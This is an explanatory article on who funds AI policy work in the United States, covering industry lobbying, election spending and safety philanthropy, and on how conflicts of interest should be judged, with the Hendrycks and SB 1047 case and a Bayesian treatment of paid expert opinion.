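# Funding and conflicts of interest in AI policy debates

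## Who pays for work on AI policy

AI policy consists of the laws, standards and voluntary agreements that govern how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence. Companies that sell AI products pay lobbyists to shape it, and their executives and investors pay for election advertising. Philanthropists, a few of whom also own shares in AI companies, pay for much of the research and campaigning in favour of stricter rules. Many of the people who work on AI policy full time are paid by one of these sources, so people often respond to a policy argument by asking who funds the person making it. Whether or not that is a good reply, answering the question requires knowing who the funders are, how much they spend, and what US law lets each kind of organisation do and keep private, since most of the money is American.

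### What people are arguing over

Several US states have written their own laws on advanced AI, but Congress has yet to agree on one. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents, as Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* summarises it. The industry's largest election group, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Overriding state laws, known as preemption, is a bargaining chip in Congress. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would write the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI (the most capable models) into federal law and, in exchange, cancel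 many state laws on AI development. People who worry about the same risks can take opposite sides on a bill. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thought the draft's safety gains were real and wanted it to get a more serious hearing, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group with ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan over it.

They also disagree about which harms to regulate. AI safety advocates argue for measures against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Other groups put present harms first, such as lost jobs, damage to children, discrimination, and data centres' use of electricity and water. The distinction is less clear in campaigns. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) describes safety and transparency groups as warning about jobs, children and the environment. The disagreement also matters in negotiations.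 Leicht doubts that child-safety groups and labour unions, which joined the alliance against preemption, would ever give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on catastrophic risk.

Some people want to slow the development of advanced AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a slowdown. The billionaires who fund the industry's election groups say they are trying to keep the United States from losing the AI race to China, according to Axios. A slowdown would work against that aim.

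### Industry money

Industry money comes from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the chip maker Nvidia, venture capital firms with stakes in AI start-ups, and the trade associations that lobby for them. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as before, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays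 the Financial Times.

Much of this lobbying has little to do with safety rules. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, lists copyright among OpenAI's subjects and 6G networks and quantum computing among Nvidia's. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. At the state level, technology companies involved in AI and cryptocurrency spent $39 million in 2025 to influence lawmakers and policy in California, according to Kimelman's *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* (2026).

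Election money on this scale is newer. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and follows a method the cryptocurrency industry worked out in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as amassing a very large fund, spending it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving to allies or potential allies in both parties. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, Stan reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The protests followed a Democratic primary in New York in which Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex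 Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

### Philanthropic money

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from donors in or near effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The Standard traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance should make no moral difference. If it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, he reasoned, it is also right to give up greater comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income. The movement's three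 main causes are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes risks from AI. Its best-known donor for a time was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader who received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud in 2024.

The largest grantmaker of this kind is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends grants funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (an early investor in Anthropic) and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grants pay for technical research, policy institutes and the Horizon fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in government offices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned article in the newsletter itbb, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety research at about $336 million since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding. The figure is unreliable,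 because the article later gives the same amount as the total for all causes since 2011. There is less doubt that one funder dominates, since Coefficient Giving has itself published an appeal for more funders to enter the field.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which itbb credits with $150 million since 2019. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. Most of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

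Philanthropists also fund AI policy work outside AI safety. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Their priorities are democracy, education, labour, culture and security, which puts them closer to people who worry about AI's present harms.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI, owns 26 per cent of the company, and all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits. One of them, PICO California, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight of the foundation. PICO's director said that its $450,000 grant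 came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

### Why Anthropic appears on both sides

Like other developers, Anthropic sells AI models and lobbies. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the network that wants stricter rules. Anthropic also has personal ties to safety philanthropy. Karnofsky, who worked at GiveWell before co-founding Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. itbb reports that Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism.

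Funding for AI policy work may grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, without naming recipients. Leicht expects many employees of AI developers to become very rich as their companies go public, and some to spend the money on AI safety politics.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", together with OpenAI and Andreessen and Horowitz, and reports over $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated political groups. NDTV Profit describes Public First's donors, including Dario Amodei, as AI safety advocates. Both descriptions are accurate, and an Anthropic donation can be added to the total for either the industry or safety advocates, depending on who is counting.

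### What each legal form allows

A company may spend any amount on lobbying, as long as it reports the spending to Congress every quarter. It may not give its own money to candidates for federal office. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, it has been allowed to pay for election advertising that it does not coordinate with a candidate, or to give to groups that run such advertising.

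A charity, called a 501(c)(3) organisation after its section of the tax code, may publish research and do limited lobbying, but it may not support or oppose candidates. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A private foundation, which typically holds the money of one family or company, must publish the names of its large donors and pay out about 5 per cent of its assets each year. A public charity does not have to do either. The OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is a public charity.

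A 501(c)(4) group may lobby without limit and run issue ads. It may also support candidates, as long as this is not its main activity. It usually does not have to name its donors publicly. Campaign Legal Center uses the common term "dark money" for election spending by groups that do not disclose their funding sources.

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates. It may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must name its donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). If a donor is a 501(c)(4) group, however, the public may learn only the group's name, so anonymous donations can reach elections this way.

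Both AI networks combine super PACs with a nonprofit. Leading the Future's main super PAC passes money to one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big) and one for Republicans (American Mission), and its nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Public First also has a super PAC for each party, alongside Public First Action. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its $40 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence elections, while Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own. The condition applies only to Anthropic's money, which may still free other donors' money for campaigning.

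### How much they spend

The table includes the totals that news organisations published after the November 2026 elections and lobbying counts from two watchdog reports, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

| Type of money | Who spends it | Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
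| Federal lobbying | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | January to September 2026 | about $18 million | All subjects; roughly half of the $37 million that POGO counts since 2024 |
| Federal lobbying | 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations | January to March 2026 | $20 million | All subjects (Issue One) |
| Election money | Leading the Future | 2025–26 election cycle | at least $54 million | The whole network (NDTV Profit) |
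| Election money | Public First | 2025–26 election cycle | over $63 million | The group's own figure (NDTV Profit) |
| Issue advocacy | Anthropic, to Public First Action | 2026 | $40 million | Public education and policy work, not elections (Libnanews) |
| Grants | Coefficient Giving | since 2017 | about $336 million | AI safety research; a doubtful figure (itbb) |
| Grants | Survival and Flourishing Fund | since 2019 | $150 million | All its grants (itbb) |
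| Grants | OpenAI Foundation | December 2025 | $40.5 million | One round, for civic and workforce groups (The Chronicle of Philanthropy) |
| Grants | Humanity AI | five years from 2025 | $500 million | A promise, not payments |

The figures in the column cover different periods, so they cannot be compared directly. Coefficient Giving's $336 million over nine and a half years averages about $35 million a year, but an average does not show any growth over that time. itbb cites a job advertisement in which Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026, without a breakdown by cause. Much grant money also pays for technical research rather than attempts to influence legislation. Lobbying reports cover every subject that a company raises with officials, and Anthropic's may include arguments for regulation.

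POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, but the amounts Infobae lists for the three companies add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two use the one in lobbying law. The different definitions are a good reason not to rank the three companies against each other, but they don't explain why the same filings produce two totals.

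The main risk in adding up election money is counting the same dollar twice. Leading the Future's main committee had taken in $75.98 million by 14 October 2026 and paid out $52.16 million, according to the FEC filings that Libnanews relays, but $47 million of those payments went to other committees, which then spent the money on campaigns. Announced sums are also higher than those in filings; the group said early on that it had $140 million committed. Stan cites a tracker that counts $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined total of $117 million. Part of the gap is spending on state politics, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Public First's own figure may also include work outside those 68 races. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026)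 gives a higher total of over $237 million by June, but that is money raised, rather than spent, across 17 groups.

Published election totals do not support the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO in October. Public First spent at least as much as Leading the Future, and both spent far less than the $166 million from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, or the more than $445 million that Elon Musk put into the same elections. His claim fits lobbying better, since the companies spend far more on it than safety groups are likely to report, though some of the companies' money is Anthropic's.

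## What counts as a conflict of interest

Whether money from an AI company or a safety philanthropist gives the recipient a conflict of interest depends on what other people trust the recipient to do. Much of the careful thinking about this comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products.

### The definition

Medicine still relies on a definition written by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose for which people rely on the professional. Thompson's examples are a patient's welfare and the validity of research (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in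 Biomedical Research*). A secondary interest is something else the professional might gain from the decision, such as money.

In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, adopted a close variant of Thompson's definition, set out in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on actions as well as judgement. Thompson's "tends" could suggest that people in this position usually give way, whereas a risk can exist even if most of them don't. The committee considered most secondary interests legitimate, including money, and objected only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

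The philosopher Michael Davis, whose work the committee consulted, holds that someone has a conflict of interest if another party relies on them to exercise judgement on its behalf and they have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. This definition is often more useful in arguments about AI policy, because an accuser who applies it has to say who is relying on whom, and for what.

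Since both accounts concern a risk, a person can have a conflict of interest and do nothing wrong. The National Academies text describes the finding as a judgement about the situation, not the professional in it. People accused of a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them, or that critics should look at the decision itself. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive. Many people affected by a decision also lack the knowledge to judge it, and the experts who could judge it may not find an error until the damage is done. This answer is strongest where people have to take a professional's word, and weaker for a published argument about a bill, which any reader can check.

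Conflicts vary in severity, which the committee measured by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely if the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the person can decide without review. Shares in a small company, for example, are a valuable interest because a single result can multiply their price. The possible harm is greater if the decision affects many people and the person is not accountable to anyone for it.

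Whether an interest creates a conflict also depends on the task. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who owns stock in a maker of artificial hips. She has a conflict when she helps write a guideline on hip disease, but not when she reviews a paper on diabetic foot ulcers. Rules that ignore this can be absurd. Harvard's Ash Center relays an example from Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung, in which the rules barred an education economist from working on federal student loan policy because she had a student loan, as tens of millions of Americans do. Fung and Thompson think such rules discredit the reasonable ones.

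### Bias, corruption, capture and advocacy

Bias is a leaning in the judgement itself. A researcher may be biased without having any outside income, and may judge fairly despite a serious conflict of interest. Corruption requires an act, such as taking money for a favourable decision. According to the National Academies text, once a gift or shareholding has actually distorted someone's judgement, the offence is of a different kind, such as scientific misconduct or a kickback, and calls for different procedures. Anyone alleging corruption therefore needs evidence of what the person did, and a list of donors is not enough.

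Regulatory capture concerns the rules themselves. Officials who own no shares in an industry may still write rules that suit it because its engineers are the only experts they meet, while an official who does own shares may write strict rules. An official may also have two duties that clash, such as promoting a country's AI industry and protecting the public from its products. The National Academies text calls this a conflict of obligation, because both interests are primary and neither clearly comes first.

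Being paid to argue one side doesn't give a defence lawyer a conflict of interest, because nobody relies on her for an impartial verdict. But her client relies on her judgement, so she would have one if she also worked for the prosecution. Lobbyists and campaigners on AI policy are in much the same position. They should be honest with the public and make clear that they are advocates, but they don't have to be impartial.

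### Whether beliefs count

A researcher who has spent ten years warning of extinction has a lot to lose by deciding that the danger is small. So does an economist who has spent as long arguing that safety laws are a mistake. This is true even if neither owns shares, and medical ethicists disagree about whether to call such a non-financial interest a conflict of interest.

In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue that the term "conflict of interest" should be reserved for financial interests. They open with a 2005 Scottish judgment on a lifelong smoker's claim against Imperial Tobacco, in which the judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side. Their premises are that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage, for which they see substantial evidence (the funding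 effect), and that confusing conflicts of interest with interests in general makes the financial ones harder to deal with. *Not All Influences on Science Are Conflicts of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2018) describes the wider use of the term as "ethical shorthand" for a variety of other issues.

Their opponents attribute two further premises to them. One is that a non-financial interest affects only particular decisions, while commercial money shifts research well beyond any one individual. The other is that people can give up a payment but not their convictions or background, so rules against non-financial interests would exclude people unfairly and narrow the range of views. Bero and Grundy would instead manage such interests by making sure that different groups are fairly represented.

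Probably the best objection is that payments are easier to detect and measure than beliefs, so a shortage of evidence about beliefs does not show that they distort judgement less (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, 2017). Beliefs have certainly distorted judgement badly in some cases. William McBride, the obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects, became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did too, and falsified data to prove it. An interest can also be a conflict even if it is difficult to manage. Convictions can push many people in the same direction at once, particularly if a funder chooses people who share them.

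Wiersma and colleagues argue that there is no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial conflicts of interest. They define an interest as a value, goal or obligation that comes with a relationship or practice, which need not involve money. They cite research in psychology and economics finding that the wish to return a favour or avoid disapproval influences people as strongly as payment does. Money and status also tend to come together, as when a drug company pays a doctor and flatters her by choosing her as a "key opinion leader". To deal with conflicts arising from beliefs, Wiersma and colleagues think a panel on prenatal sex selection could ask its members to declare their views on religion and gender without removing anyone.

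This position is too broad. Everyone who works on a question has beliefs about it, so if beliefs count as conflicts of interest, everyone has one. Wiersma and colleagues give the example of legislators whose Christian views led them to block public funding for embryonic stem cell research. But voters choose legislators partly for their moral views, so a legislator who acts on those views has not let a secondary interest displace her duty. The same is true of someone who supports strict rules because she thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. Her belief may be wrong, but it is her answer to the question and her reason for supporting the rules, rather than a separate interest that interferes with her judgment.

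The evidence does not settle the dispute. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues found only a few observational studies on the effects of non-financial interests, and these varied in quality and were rarely replicated. In one study of 200 clinical trials, 57 per cent disclosed financial interests and 4 per cent disclosed non-financial ones. Non-financial interests may be rarer, or people may just report them less often. The review also includes a case in which the two kinds of interest were hard to separate. In a trial funded by a stent manufacturer, heart specialists compared stents with bypass surgery and played down the higher death rate among patients who received stents. The chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned. Both the manufacturer's money and attachment to their own procedure gave the specialists reason to favour stents.

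The Institute of Medicine takes a middle position that works reasonably well for AI policy. It counts career advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests, along with money. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly, which does not imply that money corrupts more. On this view, a friendship, a marriage or a hoped-for job can create a conflict, and outsiders can often establish that it exists. Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, for example, is as easy to verify as a shareholding. It is better to state a belief about AI risk openly and argue about it than to treat it as a conflict of interest.

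### Four ordinary cases

A lobbyist for an AI company has a conflict of interest if she also sits on a government panel that is supposed to give neutral advice on the rules she is lobbying about, or if she takes on a second client whose interests clash with the company's. Arguing for what the company wants is not a conflict, because that is her job and the officials she meets know it.

An academic with a corporate grant can have a conflict of interest because her university, her readers and any legislators she advises rely on her for valid research. She has one if she studies the sponsor's models or testifies on rules that would affect the sponsor, however honest she is. If she works on an unrelated subject, the grant may create no conflict. The severity of a conflict depends on the terms of the funding. Under the National Academies' criteria, consulting fees that add to her own income are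 a greater concern than a grant that supports a whole department, and years of funding are a greater concern than a single payment. The risk is lower if the university has checked the contract for the sponsor's control over data and publication.

A think-tank analyst whose donor shares her views might lose her salary if new evidence changed her mind. That is a risk to her judgement even if the donor never contacts her. Analysts in this position often say that the money changed nothing because they held their views before they were hired. They may well be right about the past, but the risk remains. Whether it is a conflict of interest depends on what the think tank tells its readers. If it offers independent analysis, the analyst has a conflict because readers are relying on her judgement. She is closer to a lobbyist if it openly campaigns for a cause. This applies equally to analysts funded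 by AI companies and those funded by safety philanthropists.

An AI developer's employee who owns shares in the company and calls for regulation is usually arguing against her own financial interest, because rules that raise the company's costs would tend to lower the value of her shares. This makes it harder to explain her view by greed. But she still has a financial interest in which rules pass, because she might prefer ones that her employer can easily afford and smaller rivals cannot. If a legislator relies on her to compare two versions of a bill, her shares are a conflict of interest whichever version she recommends.

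Owning shares can also discourage people from speaking openly about a company. *SB 1047* (2024), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies warned that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up whatever equity he had in the company rather than sign an agreement not to talk about it, according to Fortune (2024). A colleague who signed, kept the shares and later advised a government on OpenAI would have a more serious conflict of interest than an outspoken employee.

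### Dan Hendrycks, Gray Swan and SB 1047

In 2024 critics accused Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety advocate, of supporting a bill his company could profit from. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered AI models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and submit to outside audits. Under the June draft that the Assembly committee analysed, audits would have started in 2028 and a new state body would have accredited the auditors. A later text of *SB 1047* moved the start of annual audits to January 2026.

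Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded, launched publicly with two AI safety products. It had operated in secret until then, so the public could not consider his stake when he testified. That week Brandon Gorrell argued on the news site Pirate Wires (2024) that the bill would create a market for Gray Swan's tools, and that Hendrycks could both profit from the rules and set the standards for compliance.

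Hendrycks replied that the audits in the bill would check whether a company had done what it claimed to have done, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Gorrell disagreed, writing that an auditor would need test data, which one of Gray Swan's products could supply. He also noted that Hendrycks called himself an adviser to the company, while its website listed him as a co-founder.

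On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047, would not become a compliance auditor and did not depend on the bill for its business. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so the market that Gorrell had predicted never came about.

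Supporters have exaggerated what Hendrycks gave up. The blog Astral Codex Ten credited him with giving away about $20 million in AI company equity, then clarified in a footnote that his Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was equity Hendrycks says he turned down in Elon Musk's company xAI.

If he was only an advocate, he arguably had no conflict of interest before he divested, although he should have disclosed the stake. But Nathan Calvin, a policy counsel at his organisation's lobbying arm, said that the organisation also gave Wiener technical advice on the bill, while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. A legislator who takes technical advice relies on the adviser's judgement, and founder's equity in a young AI safety company could plausibly affect advice on how much safety testing the law should require. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, that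 is a conflict rather than the appearance of one, because the definition is already written from the point of view of outsiders who cannot see anyone's motives. The conflict was less severe because Wiener and his staff had the final say and the hearings were public.

None of this shows that the stake influenced him. A person who believes that advanced AI is dangerous has the same reason to start a safety company as to support a safety law, so the two would go together even without a financial motive. The sale did remove the financial interest. He also told Time that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity from xAI to avoid conflicts of interest. When he became an adviser to the data-labelling company Scale AI in November 2024, he said that he was getting $12 a year and no equity (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*).

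He was still an unpaid adviser to Gray Swan and xAI. xAI supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In Bero and Grundy's view, these unpaid roles were interests but no longer conflicts of interest. Wiersma and colleagues would want him to disclose them to any legislator who asked for his advice.

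## What a funding source can and cannot show about a claim

When readers learned in July 2024 that Dan Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, they had a reason to be more careful with his testimony for SB 1047, but no new evidence about whether the bill would have made a catastrophe less likely or what it would have cost developers. People who cite a speaker's funding often treat the speaker's reliability and the truth of the claim as one question.

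### The argument in premises

A follow-the-money argument holds that a claim or speaker deserves less belief because of who funds the speaker. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Y pays X.
2. Y gains if people believe X's claim.
3. Payment influences what X says.
4. So the claim deserves less belief.

Public records often establish that Y pays X, through lobbying reports, FEC filings and foundations' lists of grants, though 501(c)(4) groups leave gaps.

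To show that a person or company would gain, accusers have to explain how the money would reach them, which they usually don't do. Brandon Gorrell did in the Gray Swan case, which gave Hendrycks a specific point to dispute. Often the gain is unclear, because a safety law can cost a large AI developer money and still hurt its smaller rivals more.

It is hardest to show that payment influences what a particular person says, since outsiders can rarely establish a motive. Accusers therefore rely on general evidence that findings correlate with funding, most of it from medicine. This evidence is good, but some of the correlation arises because funders pick people who already agree with them.

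The conclusion drawn from Y's funding of X is that X's claim deserves less belief than it would if someone independent of Y had made it. This assumes, without stating it, that the audience was taking X's word for something.

A funder's payment does not show that a claim is false, because the funder would want people to believe the claim whether or not it was true. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024) mentions that sunscreen manufacturers pay laboratories to test their products. A company with an excellent sunscreen has at least as much reason to do that as a company with a useless one. An accuser could use the funding to argue that a claim is false by showing that funders pay for this sort of claim mainly when it is false, but that would need separate evidence.

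### Ad hominem arguments and the genetic fallacy

An ad hominem argument responds to a claim by criticising the person who makes it. According to *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006), logic textbooks usually include a "circumstantial" type, which alleges that someone's position comes from self-interest or bias, and they usually call it a fallacy because it is irrelevant to the position's merits. The encyclopedia article *Ad hominem* classes fallacious attacks of this sort as genetic fallacies, which treat the origin of a claim as proof that it is true or false. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though a daydream is poor evidence for it.

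The philosopher Douglas Walton thought that textbooks were too quick to dismiss ad hominem arguments. In *Personal attack in argumentation*, Walton (2012) says that these arguments are inherently dangerous but sometimes legitimate, because a person's motives or conduct can be relevant to the issue. For example, a lawyer who shows that a witness has often lied gives the jury useful information.

Walton uses "circumstantial" more narrowly than the textbooks do, for a conflict between what people argue and what they do. His *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child commits a fallacy if he concludes that the case against smoking is worthless, because the parent may have good medical evidence. He can reasonably doubt her sincerity, though she might answer that she has tried to quit and can't. An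 executive who sells advanced AI while warning that it could kill everyone is open to the same attack. The executive may be insincere, or may think that someone less careful would otherwise build it, but the warning could be correct in either case.

An attack based on money resembles what Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, call a situationally disqualifying attack. The critic claims that something in the opponent's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view or make certain criticisms. Krabbe and Walton connect this kind of attack with bias and with "poisoning the well", discrediting people in advance so that nothing they say later can count. "You're paid to say that" can work this way. It applies equally to the person's best and worst arguments, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

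Walton lists critical questions for each type of argument, and two of them deal with most disputes about funding. The first is whether the original argument depends on the speaker's credibility. The second is whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's credibility is open to question. If the argument does depend on the speaker's credibility, a critic who only questions that credibility may well be right.

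*Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* denies that the fallacy exists, arguing that people hardly ever mean personal attacks as proof that a claim is false. One of its examples is a 2006 newspaper letter about Brigitte Bardot, who had gone to Canada to protest against the seal hunt. The letter listed her convictions in French courts for inciting hatred and asked whether she was really compassionate. The press had reported an appeal from Bardot but no arguments, so her case rested mostly on her standing, and an attack on it was relevant. The letter's author was a vice-president of the Fur Council of Canada, so readers could have questioned his interests too. The paper's defence works for the Bardot letter but is too generous as a general rule. Few critics write "and therefore the claim is false", but if their whole reply to a detailed argument is a list of donors, many readers will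 draw that conclusion.

### Testimony and evidence that readers can check

Testimony is a claim that people accept because of who makes it. If a senator's aide asks an expert how likely AI is to help someone build a biological weapon, the aide gets a number that he or she cannot work out independently. The aide has to rely on the expert's honesty and judgement, so it matters who pays her. Suppose the expert instead writes a memo arguing that a bill's audit clause exempts the largest developers, and quotes the clause. The aide can check the quotation and the expert's reading against the bill. If both are correct, they are still correct if a rival developer paid for the memo.

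Readers can check some parts of most policy work but have to trust others. A trade association's report on the cost of compliance might print its formula but withhold the interviews that supplied the hours and wages, so readers can check the arithmetic but not the inputs. They can check a published dataset for errors, but they can't tell from it whether the sponsor chose not to publish other studies. Checking also takes time and skill, and a legislator who has neither relies on someone's testimony about the data.

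Some industry scientists object to giving research any less weight because of who funded it. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, quote three who call distrust of industry research "completely irrational" because scientists in companies, government and universities had the same training, often in the same laboratories. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks company scientists are less honest. But a reader who thinks they are perfectly honest can still give a set of company studies less weight if the company had a say in which studies to run and which to publish.

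### What a paid expert's opinion is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can show how much a payment should reduce the weight of an opinion. Suppose a reader thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, which is a prior of 50 per cent. A disinterested expert endorses 90 per cent of good policies and 30 per cent of bad ones. After she endorses this one, the probability that it is good is

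(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75 per cent.

The same result is easier to see with 200 policies, half of them good. The expert endorses 90 good ones and 30 bad ones, so 90 of the 120 she endorses are good.

An expert whose funder wants a policy might endorse it 95 per cent of the time if it is good and 80 per cent of the time if it is bad. Given 100 good policies and 100 bad ones, she would endorse 175, of which 95 (54 per cent) would be good.

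| Expert | Endorses good policies | Endorses bad policies | Belief that it is good, after an endorsement | Belief that it is bad, after a condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 30% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Paid | 95% | 80% | 54% | 80% |

(The last column assumes that an expert condemns every policy that she doesn't endorse.)

A paid expert's endorsement of a policy is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against the policy. If the expert endorsed every policy, a reader who was 50 per cent confident that this one was good should stay at 50 per cent. The endorsement should lower the reader's confidence only if the expert endorses bad policies more often than good ones, and being paid doesn't usually have that effect.

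The paid expert's endorsement counts for less mainly because she endorses so many bad policies. If she endorsed 40 per cent of them instead of 80, her endorsement would raise the reader's belief to 70 per cent, slightly less than the disinterested expert's endorsement would. So two people who agree about who funds a think tank can reasonably disagree about how much to trust it if they make different guesses about how often it would defend a bad policy. The rates in this example are invented, and anyone applying it to a real organisation has to estimate them, ideally from the organisation's record.

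The discount also applies only to the weight the reader was giving the expert's word. Once a reader has worked through the expert's reasoning and found it sound, the endorsement adds little, so there is little to discount.

If the paid expert condemns the policy, it is probably bad, because her funding makes her reluctant to condemn anything. She condemns 5 of the 100 good policies and 20 of the 100 bad ones, so the reader's belief that the policy is bad should rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Her condemnation is a statement against interest, which is a statement the speaker stands to lose by making.

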